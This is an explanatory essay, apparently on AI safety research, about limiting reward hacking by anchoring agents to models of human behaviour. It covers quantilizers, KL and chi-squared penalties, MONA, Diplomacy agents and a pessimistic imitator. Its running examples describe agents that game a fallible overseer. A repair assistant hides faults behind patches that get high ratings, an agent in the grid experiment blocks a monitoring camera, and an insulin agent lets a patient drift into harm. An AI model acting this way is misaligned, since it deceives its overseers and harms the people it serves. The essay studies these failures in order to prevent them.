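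Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, combined a limit on states with a reference policy, which could be a model of human behaviour. She supposes that each state carries an unknown, non-negative penalty and that the total harm is the sum of the penalties in the states visited, with later visits counting for less. All the designer knows is that the reference policy's expected penalty is at most 1. The agent prepares for the worst assignment of penalties consistent with this, and Kosoy proves that it should then maximize:

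expected reward − η × (largest ratio of the agent's visits to the reference policy's visits)

The weight η sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends on the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the agent's policy is in a state to how often the human policy is. Kosoy's agent is therefore penalized if it becomes much more likely than a human to reach some state, even if its individual steps look ordinary.

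Computing the agent's policy is not much harder than ordinary optimization. In a known environment with finitely many states, the agent can find the policy in polynomial time, and with standard discounting it can choose each action from the current state alone. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, this one generally has to randomize, and it depends on the starting state because the worst assignment of penalties does.

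Whether the limit works depends on what counts as a state. In the trading example, random trading would almost never put a hostile AI in the file on the other computer, so the limit applies to that outcome if the state includes the file, but not if it includes only share prices. For the repair assistant, the state would have to include the number of faults already hidden in the program. A cap of 10 would then keep the chance of two or more hidden faults in 100 jobs below 4.6%, compared with the 26% that a cap on each job allows.

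*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes a similar case against the usual KL penalty, which compares the agent's choices with the reference policy's in each situation the agent meets. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and its score puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The agent can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every decision, so that each choice looks normal while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

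The divergence per step can be tiny because a small change at the right moment is enough for the agent to cause harm. Suppose the reference policy falls into an irreversible bad state once in 10,000 steps and the agent does so once in 1,000. Until that happens, the KL divergence is about 0.0014 nats per step. After 500 steps, the agent has a 39% chance of being in the bad state, compared with 5% for the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty on the average divergence between action choices fails to rule this out. However the designer scales the penalty, there is some environment where an agent beats the reference policy on the penalized score but does worse in true value.

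The proof concerns the average KL divergence per step, and a limit on the total is stricter. The distribution of states at any moment can't diverge more than the distribution of the sequences of actions and events that led to it, so a small total KL divergence keeps the states close to those that human imitation would produce. But harmless differences in wording or timing also count toward the total, and a designer may have to raise the limit so far that the protection becomes weak.

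Laidlaw and colleagues prefer to penalize the chi-squared divergence, the order-2 penalty described earlier, between the states and actions that the two policies visit. Let *r* be the correlation between approval and true value over the reference policy's visits, and let σ be the standard deviation of each over those visits. They prove that:

gain in true value / σ(true value) ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in approval / σ(approval) − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

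In the single-job repair example, *r* is only about 0.10 because the approval model's one error is so large that it dominates the correlation. The formula guarantees that the quantilizer with q = 0.1 outperforms the human by at least 0.03, and the actual gain is 0.17.

The correlation *r* between approval and true value is hard to estimate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, explains that the recommended penalty keeps the agent close to the reference policy when the correlation is weak. But a sample of 300 human repairs has a 74% chance of containing no patch that hides the fault. Approval and true value would then match perfectly in the sample, so *r* would appear to be 1 and the formula would recommend no penalty.

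### What the experiments on states found

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in several simulations. Two of the reference policies are based at least partly on human behavior. The traffic policy imitates a standard model of human driving, and the pandemic policy draws on both real governments' strategies and hand-written ones. The glucose policy imitates an automatic controller, and the policy for a simple tomato-watering game is a trained agent that sometimes acts at random.

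The table gives the median true value over five training runs. Higher is better, so for negative numbers closer to zero is better.

| Simulation | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,250 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −48,900 | −47,600 |
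| Tomato watering | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Comparing states helped most in the glucose simulation, where the action penalty never improved on the reference policy and the state penalties came close to the −43,400 scored by an agent trained on the true value. Most of that improvement came from including states, since switching from KL to chi-squared added little. In traffic, the action penalty did nearly as well as the state penalties.

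These results use the best penalty weight for each method, which the researchers identified using the true value. A developer wouldn't have the true value, and a poorly chosen weight can still be disastrous. In traffic, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave −1,150 at its best weight and about −54,000 at a quarter of that weight.

The state penalty is also harder to compute. The researchers train a second network to distinguish the agent's visits from the reference policy's, then use its output to estimate the ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. If both policies reach some disastrous state only once in a million visits, the training data will probably contain no examples from either, so the network's output can't show whether the agent goes there ten times too often.

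Laidlaw and colleagues show that comparing actions and comparing states give the same penalty for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. They expect the penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, where many actions can lead to the same situation.

### Schemes, and errors that need no scheme

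A long series of decisions also lets an agent set something up now and benefit from it later. MONA, the training method described in the first section, removes the incentive to do this by optimizing each step only for its own rating. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state and rating but not later states or ratings, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

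The MONA paper tests whether the protection lasts over longer sequences of decisions in a small grid where the agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. Agents that optimized over enough steps learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimize over more steps to perform well, which brought it closer to the number of steps at which cheating began.

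Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that such schemes never happen. Farquhar and colleagues note that an action might earn high approval for its own sake and also happen to set up a later cheat. They consider finding such a scheme by accident much less dangerous than searching for one. In a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, David Lindner, another of MONA's designers, gave another reason to worry more about long schemes than about cheats within a step. A long sequence can carry an agent into situations that people don't understand, where they may trust the measured score more than their own judgement.

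Filan suggested that MONA would fail if the overseer foresaw that a plan would lead to a high score but not that it would do so dishonestly. The overseer would then approve the plan's first step, as when a business plan promises large profits and its fraud is hard to spot. An overseer who didn't foresee the high score wouldn't reward the first step, and one who foresaw both the score and the dishonesty would reject it. Lindner agreed that the failure could happen, particularly if a prediction market supplied the approval, but thought it less likely than the other two cases.

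MONA complements a limit on each action, because an agent that doesn't coordinate its trades has no reason to encode a program in them. It doesn't prevent errors that need no coordination. If the overseer slightly overrates a low dose of insulin every time, a MONA agent will give a low dose every time, and the patient will deteriorate even though the agent never planned this. The repair assistant hides its faults one job at a time, so MONA doesn't change its 63% chance of hiding at least one fault over 100 jobs.

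The two methods also favour different step sizes. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that people can evaluate each one accurately and no single step can do unacceptable damage, but the ratio cap gets weaker as the number of steps grows. Suppose writing the patch takes ten steps, and a human who has taken the earlier steps takes the next one with probability 0.5. The human still completes the patch in about one job in 1,000. If the overseer gives each of these steps the top rating, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at every step takes all ten and hides the fault in every job.

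To bring the rate of hidden faults back to 1% of jobs, the designer would have to raise q to about 0.79 at each step. Alternatively, the overseer could still rate each small step, but the designer could apply the cap to the finished repair, ranking complete repairs by their combined ratings. The assistant would then hide the fault in 1% of jobs at q = 0.1. However, MONA removes the incentive to plan across steps, and choosing among complete repairs by their combined ratings would bring some of it back.

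## How capable can an agent be while staying human-like?

An anchored agent can outperform the people it imitates by making their rare successes common. But the rarer the success, the looser the anchor has to be. If an agent reliably does what people manage once in a million attempts, its anchor may also let it do a million times as much harm as they do.

### The price of a one-in-a-million solution

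Suppose some faults have a brilliant repair that programmers find once in a million attempts. To succeed nearly every time, a quantilizer needs a q about equal to the human success rate, as with the Sudoku puzzles. The table shows what this requires.

| How often people succeed | Harm allowed, compared with a human's | KL divergence from B | Average draws per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 times | 2.3 nats | 10 |
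| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | 6.9 nats | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million times | 13.8 nats | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion times | 20.7 nats | 1 billion |

The KL divergence needed to always do something that people rarely do grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so a very loose anchor can look fairly tight. A budget of 13.8 nats is only twice 6.9, but it lets the agent do anything that people do at least once in a million attempts, every time. It also lets the agent do, up to 70% of the time, something that people do once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q set to one in a million would do that at most once in 1,000 attempts.

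A KL penalty has to be correspondingly weak. According to *How Many Samples Is RL Worth* (2026), which compares sampling and training for image generators, when approval is pass or fail and the penalty has weight β, the best agent's log-odds of passing are exactly 1/β higher than B's. Raising a pass rate from one in a million to 90% therefore requires a β of about 0.06.

The harm bound soon stops being useful as q shrinks. In the repair example, the approval model overrates the average human repair by 0.011 and the patch by 11, so the bound gives no information once q is below 0.001. With q at one in a million, the bound guarantees an average overrating of at most 0.1 only if people hide faults less than once in 110 million repairs. To be 95% confident of that, a designer would need to examine about 330 million repairs and find no patches.

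The outcome depends on whether the approval model rates the brilliant repair above the patch. If it does, the quantilizer makes the brilliant repair every time and does no harm. If it rates the patch higher, the quantilizer hides the fault every time. A larger q hardly helps, because patches are 1,000 times as common as brilliant repairs and go onto the shortlist first, so no value of q produces the brilliant repair in more than about one job in 1,000.

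Training still requires finding the solution, which can take many attempts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train reasoning models, draws several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *DAPO* (2025), a variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, draws 16. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance that at least one of the 16 succeeds is about 1 in 62,500, and a group of 16 failures provides no training signal. Training works better when easier problems or partial successes lead towards the solution. The model can then improve gradually, although each improvement takes it further from B.

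### Strong play in a game with human partners

Board games provide the best evidence that an agent can be very strong while anchored to human play. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) started with networks that imitate human players, then added a search that looks ahead while staying close to the imitation. This made the chess and Go programs much stronger. Some versions beat the plain imitator in more than 90% of games and also predicted human moves slightly better, probably because people look ahead too.

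They then turned to Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances on a map of Europe. All players move at once, and in the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal cooperation through their moves. Jacob and colleagues' algorithm, piKL-hedge, chooses each move as follows:

1. An imitation network suggests up to 30 likely moves for each player.
2. A second network estimates the score each player would get from a combination of those moves.
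3. The algorithm simulates many rounds of all seven players choosing at once. Over time, each player's probability of choosing a move approaches the human probability times exp(average score/λ), rescaled to add up to 1. This is the same reweighting that a KL penalty produces, with λ in place of β.
4. The agent draws its real move from the average of its simulated choices.

With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. Even the search without a penalty considered only moves from the imitation network, so this comparison doesn't show what would happen with no human anchor.

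*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) added reinforcement learning through self-play. Its agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as varying in how closely they follow the human imitation, so it draws a new λ for each simulated player in every round. One of its two versions, "High", kept the simulated players closer to human play during training.

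Four agents played 200 games against 62 people, whose skill ranged from beginner to expert. Each game had one agent and six humans, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3%. The humans knew that an AI was playing, but not which player it was. They earned an hourly wage rather than prizes, which gave them less reason to collude.

| Agent | Games | Average score (± standard error) | Elo rank among 43 regular players |
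|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot, trained to beat a pure imitation of humans | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA, trained by self-play without human data | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even clearly better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. But in a larger test against other programs, the two Diplodocus agents scored 28–29% and BRBot 18%, with standard errors of about one percentage point. Three expert players reviewed the games with humans without knowing which agent was which, and each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

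DORA's results suggest why human data helped. The same self-play method had reached superhuman strength in two-player Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with. With seven players, an agent has to understand what people mean by their moves, and self-play can settle on conventions that no human shares. An anchor is therefore valuable in Diplomacy largely because the other players are human.

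Diplodocus is weaker evidence that a *tightly* anchored agent can be strong. It models the other players as fairly human-like, but after the first turn it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, raising a move's expected score by one percentage point multiplies its odds by e^100 if the search runs long enough. The version of piKL-hedge with λ = 0.1 stayed much closer to human play, but it was improving on a weak imitator.

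A game score also differs from approval as a target. The rules determine who holds each territory, so an agent can't gain points by misleading an evaluator. Human-like play raises the score in Diplomacy, so the anchor and the reward favour many of the same moves. In the repair example they conflict, because people almost never take the action with the highest approval. Diplomacy shows that an anchored agent can be skilled, but it doesn't test whether a skilled agent would stop exploiting a mistaken overseer.

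### Imitating people who have AI tools

An agent can be made more capable by having it imitate more capable demonstrators. Christiano suggests imitating a human who works with an AI when the human alone isn't good enough at a task. For example, a person operating a robot by remote control could leave the basic motions to one AI, while a second AI learns from the recordings how to combine those motions into a complex task. If good tools raised the rate of brilliant repairs from one in a million to one in ten, a quantilizer could use q = 0.1 instead of one in a million.

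The anchor then includes the assisted person's mistakes, even those that the tools introduce. Once the tools have done most of the selection, further selection can do more harm than good. Suppose programmers with an AI tool make the excellent repair in 90% of jobs and the ordinary repair in 9%, but in 1% they accept a neat-looking patch from the tool that hides the fault. A perfect imitation of these programmers scores about 0.67, almost as much as the 0.69 of the quantilizer anchored to unassisted programmers. But a quantilizer anchored to the assisted programmers, with q = 0.1, would hide the fault in 10% of jobs and score −0.28.

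The new imitator can serve as the tool for the next round of demonstrations, which is the idea behind Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification. Each round could make the demonstrators more capable, but also less like the people whose long record of ordinary behaviour made them a reassuring anchor. Those people may never have seized control of a company's computers only because they never had a tool that could do it.

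### Anchoring small reasoning steps

A designer can also divide a hard task into steps that people often get right. If a brilliant repair takes 20 steps of reasoning, and programmers get each one right half the time, they complete the repair about once in a million attempts. An agent that can recognize correct steps needs about two draws for each, or 40 in all, instead of a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 at every step would then complete the repair every time.

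This saves a lot of computation, but it doesn't keep the agent any closer to the human distribution. The increases multiply across steps, so the KL divergence is still about 13.9 nats. The safety benefit has to come from better oversight, since a person may notice a bad step more easily than a flaw in a finished plan. That wouldn't help with the ten-step patch described earlier, where the overseer approves of every step.

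### Ideas that nobody has yet

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a harder problem in 2026. In Demski's suggested design, the overseer judges each plan by his current views, which reflect only current knowledge. An AI inventing a new kind of nanotechnology would consider plans that rest on concepts nobody has formed yet. An overseer can't identify the promising plans among those he doesn't understand, and neither can a learned model of him.

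The imitation model has the same limitation. People can't act deliberately on a concept they don't have, so B gives almost no probability to actions that rely on such concepts, and the agent would need an extremely loose anchor to take them. Teaching the overseer the new concepts first would help, but the agent would have to do the teaching. The overseer would then be judging plans using views the agent had shaped, which Demski's design was meant to prevent.

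Human scientists can develop new concepts, but Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that even a very good imitator could not. He imagines training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks and asking it to go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail. A human student's brain changes as she spends weeks building each idea on the last, but the model's parameters stay fixed, so it has to make sense of the textbooks again for every word it writes, in a limited number of processing steps. Nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it.

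In the discussion, one critic replied that the model could write explanations suited to its own way of reading, so that it could grasp the ideas quickly later. Byrnes answered that such notes are just one more textbook. The critic thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write notes that work, and added that automating AI research may not require many deep new concepts. Both points seem reasonable, but the first is a weak defence of staying close to an imitation, because it relies on reinforcement learning to supply a skill that imitation might not.

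Byrnes's problem is most serious for work that requires new concepts. A brilliant repair may be very rare but still use only ideas that a programmer can follow once somebody shows them. Byrnes still sees a possible role for approval. He points out that a physicist can take pride in being honest because someone he admires values honesty, even if that person couldn't judge ideas in string theory. An overseer might similarly approve of an agent's honesty and loyalty without understanding its technical plans. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build such an agent, and it would still need something other than the overseer's approval to determine which plans are likely to work.

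### Do reasoning models still have a KL penalty?

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. The influential reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with one, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *DAPO* removed it in March 2025, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from where it started. *UloRL* (2025) followed *DAPO* in removing it, and *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, sets it to zero.

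*Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a problem similar to the capability ceiling. It trains a model to answer quickly or stop reasoning early when a question is easy. The starting model rarely does either, so a penalty for departing from that model would discourage the behaviour the researchers want.

The type of reward matters too. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that a learned reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on, so a model trained against it has to stay close to that kind of text. A program that checks a mathematical answer against the correct one doesn't have this weakness. To avoid reward hacking, *DAPO* uses such a program instead of a reward model.

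*DAPO* raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from near zero to 50%, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. It removed the penalty but didn't test the effect of that change separately. It kept a limit on each round of training, which removes the incentive to make any token more than 1.28 times as likely as it was before the round. This limit steadies the training but doesn't anchor the model, because 56 rounds at the limit would make a token a million times more likely.

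Some methods keep a penalty. *iGRPO* (2026), which trains a model to improve on its own drafts, applies one to every token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a penalty made GRPO collapse when the reward came only at the end of a task. That penalty kept the model close to its own recent version, and the models started from scratch, so the result is about stable training rather than human-like behaviour.

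A penalty in the training code may also have less effect than its name suggests. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that one common way of adding the KL term has, on average, no effect on training. The version in standard GRPO estimates the right quantity, KL(agent ‖ B), but trains the model roughly as a penalty on KL(B ‖ agent) would, and that penalty barely discourages a rare patch. In the repair example with β = 0.45, the best agent hides the fault in 0.3% of jobs under the intended penalty and 2.1% under the reversed one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes a correction for this problem.

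These methods are published, but *DAPO* says that the developers of leading reasoning models conceal key details of their training. Among the published methods, dropping the penalty makes sense when a program can check the answer and the check is hard to cheat. An approval-maximizing agent may still need an anchor, because its reward comes from a fallible judge. Keeping the penalty doesn't by itself make an agent human-like. In *Learning When to Think*, for instance, the starting model had learned from another model's output, so a penalty would have anchored it to a machine's way of reasoning.

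The two kinds of training are also hard to keep apart. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines reasoning, tool use and training on human preferences in a single stage, with automatic checks for some tasks and a learned judge for others. A developer could keep a strong penalty only where the judge is fallible, but all the tasks change the same network. A model that has moved far from its starting point to solve mathematics problems may therefore behave less like a human when seeking approval.

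## Can the anchor be made more reliable?

An anchored agent relies on a model of human behaviour, a rule that limits its distance from that model, and an approval model. Researchers have proposed repairs to all three, but most fix only the part they target. For example, a better measure of distance does not correct an inaccurate model of human behaviour.

### An imitation model that asks for help

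A careful predictor gives some probability to things people would never do, which a reward-seeking agent can exploit. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda designed an imitator with the opposite tendency in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their *pessimistic imitator* starts with a list of possible models of the human, each with a weight. At each step, it does the following:

1. It updates the weights according to how well each model has predicted the human's choices. The imitator's own choices don't count as evidence.
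2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. If the kept models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the human to choose.

In the example of the programmers who switch to a new language, an imitator with α well below one in a million keeps both the main hypothesis, that they hide a fault once in 1,000 jobs, and the rival, that they always do so after the switch. After the switch, it gives a patch that hides the fault a probability of 0.001 and honest repairs a probability of zero, because the rival rules them out. It therefore asks a programmer 99.9% of the time. The first honest repair by a programmer eliminates the rival,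 so the imitator stops asking.

To see why this makes a better anchor, let P be the pessimistic imitator's distribution and suppose the true human distribution H is among the kept models. Then:

- P(*x*) ≤ H(*x*) for every action *x*, because P(*x*) is the lowest probability in a set that includes H(*x*).
- So ln[agent(*x*)/P(*x*)] ≥ ln[agent(*x*)/H(*x*)], and averaging over the agent's choices gives KL(agent ‖ P) ≥ KL(agent ‖ H).

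An agent that stays within a KL budget against P therefore stays within the same budget against the real human. The same argument applies to a quantilizer's ratio cap. With an ordinary Bayesian predictor, the agent could hide the fault in every job after the switch using about 14 nats in total. With P, each patch uses at least 6.9 nats, so a lifetime budget of 20 nats allows at most two patches made with certainty. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

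Sometimes no agent can satisfy the budget because P assigns almost no probability to anything. The agent must then be allowed to refuse to act, and ideally it hands the decision to a person.

How often it asks depends on *w*, the starting weight of the true model of the human. The true model stays among the kept ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, so α should be well below *w*. If there are A possible actions, the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking, added up over its whole life, have an expected total of at most:

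A × (24/*w* + 12) / α³

Because this total is finite, the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop asking. For example, if its chance of asking at step *t* were 1/√*t*, the cubes of these chances would add up to about 2.6, but it would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

The designers tried the method on an invented travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of her, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which involved a request, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or on about 4% of the requests. No client quit in 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's upper limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful for estimating how much help a real system would need.

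Nobody can yet run the method at scale, because the exact version has to weigh every program that might describe the human, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation. A small group of separately trained networks could replace the kept models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. If all the networks miss the same possibility, none of them will lower the probability of the dangerous action.

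The pessimistic imitator is the only repair here designed for a wrong B, and it works only if the list includes a correct model of the human. Its designers concede that this is often unrealistic. They think a close approximation might be enough, but they haven't proved it. The method also doesn't remove mistakes that people actually make, so a quantilizer anchored to it would still multiply the probability of the one patch in 1,000.

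### A penalty on the ratio itself

The chi-squared penalty, the order-2 alternative to KL described earlier, depends on the average ratio of the agent's probabilities to B's instead of the average log-ratio. Suppose an agent hides the fault in 10% of jobs. If B does so once in 1,000 jobs, the patch adds 0.46 to the KL divergence and 10 to the average ratio. If B does so once in a million, those figures rise to 1.15 and 10,000.

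The average ratio matters because it determines how far a test of the approval model on human-like actions can be trusted. Let C be the agent's average ratio and ε² the approval model's average squared error on B's actions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

average error on the agent's actions ≤ √(C × ε²)

A small KL divergence gives no comparable assurance from ε² alone. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a training method on this fact. They prove that, with a well-chosen β, the trained model falls short of any comparison policy by at most a constant times √(C × ε²), where C is now the comparison policy's average ratio. A policy with a small C is *well covered*, meaning that B already takes that policy's actions reasonably often. The model therefore does nearly as well as the best well-covered policy, even if the approval model is badly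 wrong about actions that B hardly ever takes.

The protection weakens as the agent aims for repairs that people make less often. Always making the excellent repair has a C of 10, while always making a brilliant repair that people manage once in a million attempts has a C of a million. In the second case, ε would have to be below 0.0001 to keep √(C × ε²) below 0.1.

The proof also assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy and that people's preferences follow from a single underlying score for each answer. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can give such a guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may be circular.

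Their method changes one line of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats β × ln(ratio) as the model's implied approval of an answer, and the new method uses β × (ratio + ln(ratio)) instead. If approval runs from 0 to 1, this lowers the largest possible ratio from about exp(1/β) to about 1 + 1/β, or from about 22,000 to about 11 when β = 0.1.

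An example adapted from theirs shows the benefit. Half the time, B gives a safe answer worth 0.5, and nearly all the rest of the time it gives a worthless answer. It also gives two rare answers with probability 0.0005 each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. There is a 14% chance that 1,000 comparisons include neither rare answer, so the approval model may swap their values. If it does, at β = 0.05 a KL-penalized agent gives the bad rare answer 96% of the time, while an agent with the new penalty gives it about 0.5% of the time. The KL-penalized agent gives the safe answer at most about 94% of the time, whatever the value of β.

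In the repair example, a chi-squared penalty scores 0.62 at its best setting, compared with 0.69 for the quantilizer and at most about 0.52 for a KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty also beats the human at any β above about 0.012, so the designer has much more room for error in choosing β. However, the formal guarantee rules nothing out here. The patch's single large error makes ε² equal to 0.121, so even for the excellent repair the bound allows an error of 1.1, which is more than the whole approval scale.

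Huang and colleagues compared their method with DPO by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize posts. They used GPT-4o to measure how often the summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
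| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which is the usual setting for DPO, the difference is within the margin of error. The new method's advantage is that it tolerates long training and a badly chosen β. Part of this advantage comes from stronger restraint, since at the same β it kept the model much closer to its starting point.

InferenceTimePessimism, the replacement for best-of-N described earlier, applies the chi-squared penalty when the model answers rather than during training. It samples answers, uses them to estimate a threshold, and accepts each answer with a probability proportional to how far its approval exceeds the threshold. This takes on the order of 1/β samples, whereas imitating a KL penalty the same way can take exp(1/β).

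Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism on school mathematics. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N with 8,192 draws was 5.6% less accurate than a single draw, while InferenceTimePessimism was 0.9% more accurate. With the two strongest reward models, both methods gained about 12 or 13%, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because the researchers picked its best β but held N fixed for best-of-N. They suspect that right-or-wrong tasks hide the advantage of InferenceTimePessimism, because on such tasks the average ratio and the largest ratio are the same for the best policy.

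None of this corrects B. If B makes the patch ten times too likely, the β setting that scored 0.62 instead scores −0.83, and no setting beats pure imitation.

### Staying where the approval model has data

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) restrict the agent to the kinds of answer that the reward model was trained on. Their method learns which tokens tend to come next in that training data, and assigns the lowest possible value to any token with zero probability there. Every other token counts as supported and keeps its ordinary value, so the agent can move any distance from B using supported tokens. They prove that training then steadily improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

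A check of whether support is a useful test compared the reward model's preferences with a gold model's on answers that a language model produced during training. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the answers contained only supported tokens and on 58.1% when they didn't (guessing would give 50%). Unsupported answers became more common as training went on.

The method needs little extra computation, because one network can predict both the reward and the next token. But it assumes that the reward model is reliable wherever it has data, and 75.9% agreement leaves many errors there. In the repair example, if the approval model's training data contains no patch, the assistant can't use one and makes the excellent repair every time. If the data contains even one patch that reviewers liked, the assistant is unrestrained by the rule and hides the fault every time.

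Errors in B matter less here, since the rule refers to the reward model's data instead. But the model of that data can be wrong in the same way. A neural network usually gives every token some probability, so a practical version of the rule needs a cut-off, and any action the network wrongly places above it goes unpenalized.

### Marking down unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, leave the reward model as it is and subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from its score. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the base model. The second network does this well for answers like those it has seen and badly for strange ones, so its squared error measures how unusual an answer is. The system draws N answers and returns the one with the highest value of:

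approval − λ × squared error

Exploration methods in reinforcement learning use the same kind of error as a bonus, to make agents curious about new situations.

In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model ranked the answers, and a program checked whether they were right. The reward model was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard includes tasks outside mathematics. The table gives the best accuracy at any number of draws, then the accuracy at 512 draws.

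| Answers chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and some of it elsewhere. But ignoring the reward model worked best on the two harder sets, so the reward model hurt performance there and the penalty only partly offset the harm. A designer with a reward model that bad would do better to replace it.

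Part of the gain may also come from formatting. Yu and colleagues show one long, wrong response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 and the combined score ranked 996th. They think the penalty caught it because the response didn't present its final answer in the required form. Catching this is useful, but a skilled exploit might be perfectly formatted.

Training the second network requires prompts but no human labels, and the penalty takes about as much computation as the reward. A larger second network reproduced the features with about half the error, but using it led to worse answers because it could reproduce the features of strange answers too. Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty beats ordinary best-of-N by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(ln N), but only in a simplified setting where true value is linear and several strong conditions hold.

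The method's central assumption is that exploits look unusual. But a patch that hides a fault may look much like any other tidy change, and an excellent repair may look strange because few people would have thought of it. The method also uses B's output as the standard for what is typical, so errors in B can change what the assistant chooses. Suppose the penalty were −λ × ln B(*x*). With a perfect B, λ = 0.05 is enough to make the assistant choose the excellent repair. If B makes the patch ten times too likely, the assistant chooses the patch at that λ, and preventing this requires a λ of at least 0.087.

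### Labelling what optimization would find

People can also correct the approval model directly by labeling outputs, but experts asked to label typical outputs will rarely see the ones the agent is about to exploit. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows which outputs to label when the budget for labels is small.

One method starts with all the approval models that might plausibly be correct and the KL-penalized agent that training on each one would produce. It assigns each output the highest probability that any of these agents gives it, then scales these values to add up to 1. Experts label outputs drawn from the resulting distribution, called the *envelope*, and their labels are used to correct the approval model before the real training begins.

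To justify this, they bound how far the final agent falls short of one trained on true value, counting the KL penalty in both scores:

shortfall ≤ (1/2β) × coverage factor × remaining error

The remaining error is the variance of the corrected approval model's error over the labelling distribution. The coverage factor is a plausible agent's probability of producing an output divided by the probability of choosing that output for labelling, taken at the output where this ratio is largest. A theorem of Shtarkov's shows that the envelope minimizes the worst-case value of this factor.

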